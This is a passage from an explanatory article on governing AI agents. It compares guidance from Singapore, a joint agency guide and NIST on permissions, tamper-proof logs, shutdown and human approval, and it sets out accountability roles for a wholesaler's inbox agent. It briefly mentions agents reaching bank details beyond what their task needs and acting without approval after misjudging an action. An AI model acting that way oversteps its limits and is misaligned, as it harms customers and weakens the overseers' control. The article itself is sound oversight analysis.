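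| Limited permissions | The minimum for the task, checked at every request | Ask how to set a minimum when an agent's actions are hard to predict | The minimum for the task, and never more than the authorising person has |
| Logs | Full records that agents can't alter | Ask how to make records tamper-proof | Full records that nobody can delete |
| Power to stop | Let people interrupt a task; agents stop and ask when uncertain | Ask how to revoke an agent's keys | Take faulty agents offline, and shut them down in the worst cases |
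| Enforcement | None | None | None |

The texts are weakest in the first row, which is the closest to Anscombe's point, because none of them clearly requires a named person. Singapore's framework lets a company tie an agent's identity to another agent, which can't be held accountable, or to a department, where each person may assume someone else is responsible. Elsewhere the framework states that humans remain accountable, so the chain presumably has to end with a person, though the framework doesn't say so.

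Singapore's rule that an agent should never have more permissions than the person who authorises it is sensible, but it would not have helped the wholesaler, whose agent had exactly the sales manager's permissions. The separate rule that an agent should have only the permissions its task requires would have kept the wholesaler's agent away from the bank details.

The joint guide is the most cautious. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider whether they could drop a repetitive task instead of automating it. Many companies already use agents for more than this. The guide also says that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide when an action needs human approval. Otherwise, an agent that misjudged an action as harmless would go ahead without requesting approval.

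Deciding what is low-risk can be difficult. Dayos, an automation company featured in Singapore's framework, sorts requests to its IT department by how much damage a mistake would do, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, proposes solutions for another 30% that an engineer must approve, and does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

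The first group includes password resets, which Dayos classes as low in severity and fully reversible. That seems too generous, because a company can undo a reset it granted to an impostor but not what the impostor did with the account in the meantime. Dayos audits a sample of these decisions about every two weeks, by which time an intruder could be gone.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells privacy technology, describes stricter limits on its payroll agent. Each month the director of human resources issues a digital authorisation listing which employees' records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Special hardware blocks anything outside those terms and records the attempt. This makes clear who approved what, but the description is the company's own, and few businesses would build anything so elaborate.

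The NIST project leaves out untrusted agents from outside an organisation, though it may cover public-facing agents later. Starting with the easier problem is sensible, but in July Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents were in its systems, and it could not have found out from guidance on managing a company's own agents.

### Whether anything makes companies follow the guidance

No company faces a fine simply for ignoring any of the three texts. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners disclaim liability for any loss from relying on their guide. Such disclaimers are routine, but they mean a company can't pass the blame to the agencies by saying it followed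 their advice.

Voluntary guidance can still become binding. A customer can contractually require a supplier to follow it, and an insurer can make following it a condition of cover. A court may also use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

NIST's work could have the most force in the long run. NIST maintains a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and many private companies also adopt. It has proposed "overlays", which adapt the catalogue to particular technologies, for both single agents and groups of agents. If agencies have to apply them, their suppliers probably will too, though companies that never sell to the government could still ignore them.

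### One agent and the people responsible for it

PwC Singapore, another company in the framework's case studies, divides the work on an agent system that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the business needs the system and remains accountable for its responsible use. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it. The same division could work for the wholesaler's inbox agent, although a bad payment does much more damage than a bad draft.

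| Duty | Who has it at the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Approve the agent's purpose, and explain any failure to customers and the board | Head of operations |
| Give the agent its own login, limited to phone numbers and addresses, and keep its logs where it can't edit them | IT manager |
| Write the agent's instructions and report odd changes to records | Sales manager |
| Phone the customer, on the number already on file, before changing any bank details | Finance manager |
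| Respond to alerts, and stop the agent without asking anyone | On-call IT engineer, with a named deputy |
| Read the suppliers' liability caps and the insurance policy before launch and at each renewal | Finance director |

The company should write people's names beside these job titles and confirm that each person has agreed. It also needs to reassign a person's duties before they leave. In a small firm one person may hold several roles, but someone else should also check the permissions that the IT manager grants.

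IMDA recommends refusing an agent's action by default when its human supervisor can't be reached, and the on-call engineer won't always answer. For the wholesaler, that would mean some customers' phone numbers stay out of date until morning. IMDA also recommends tracking how often reviewers reject requests and how quickly they respond, because someone who approves everything within two seconds probably isn't reading. The finance manager's check is harder to rush because it requires phoning the customer, who will say if they never asked to change banks.
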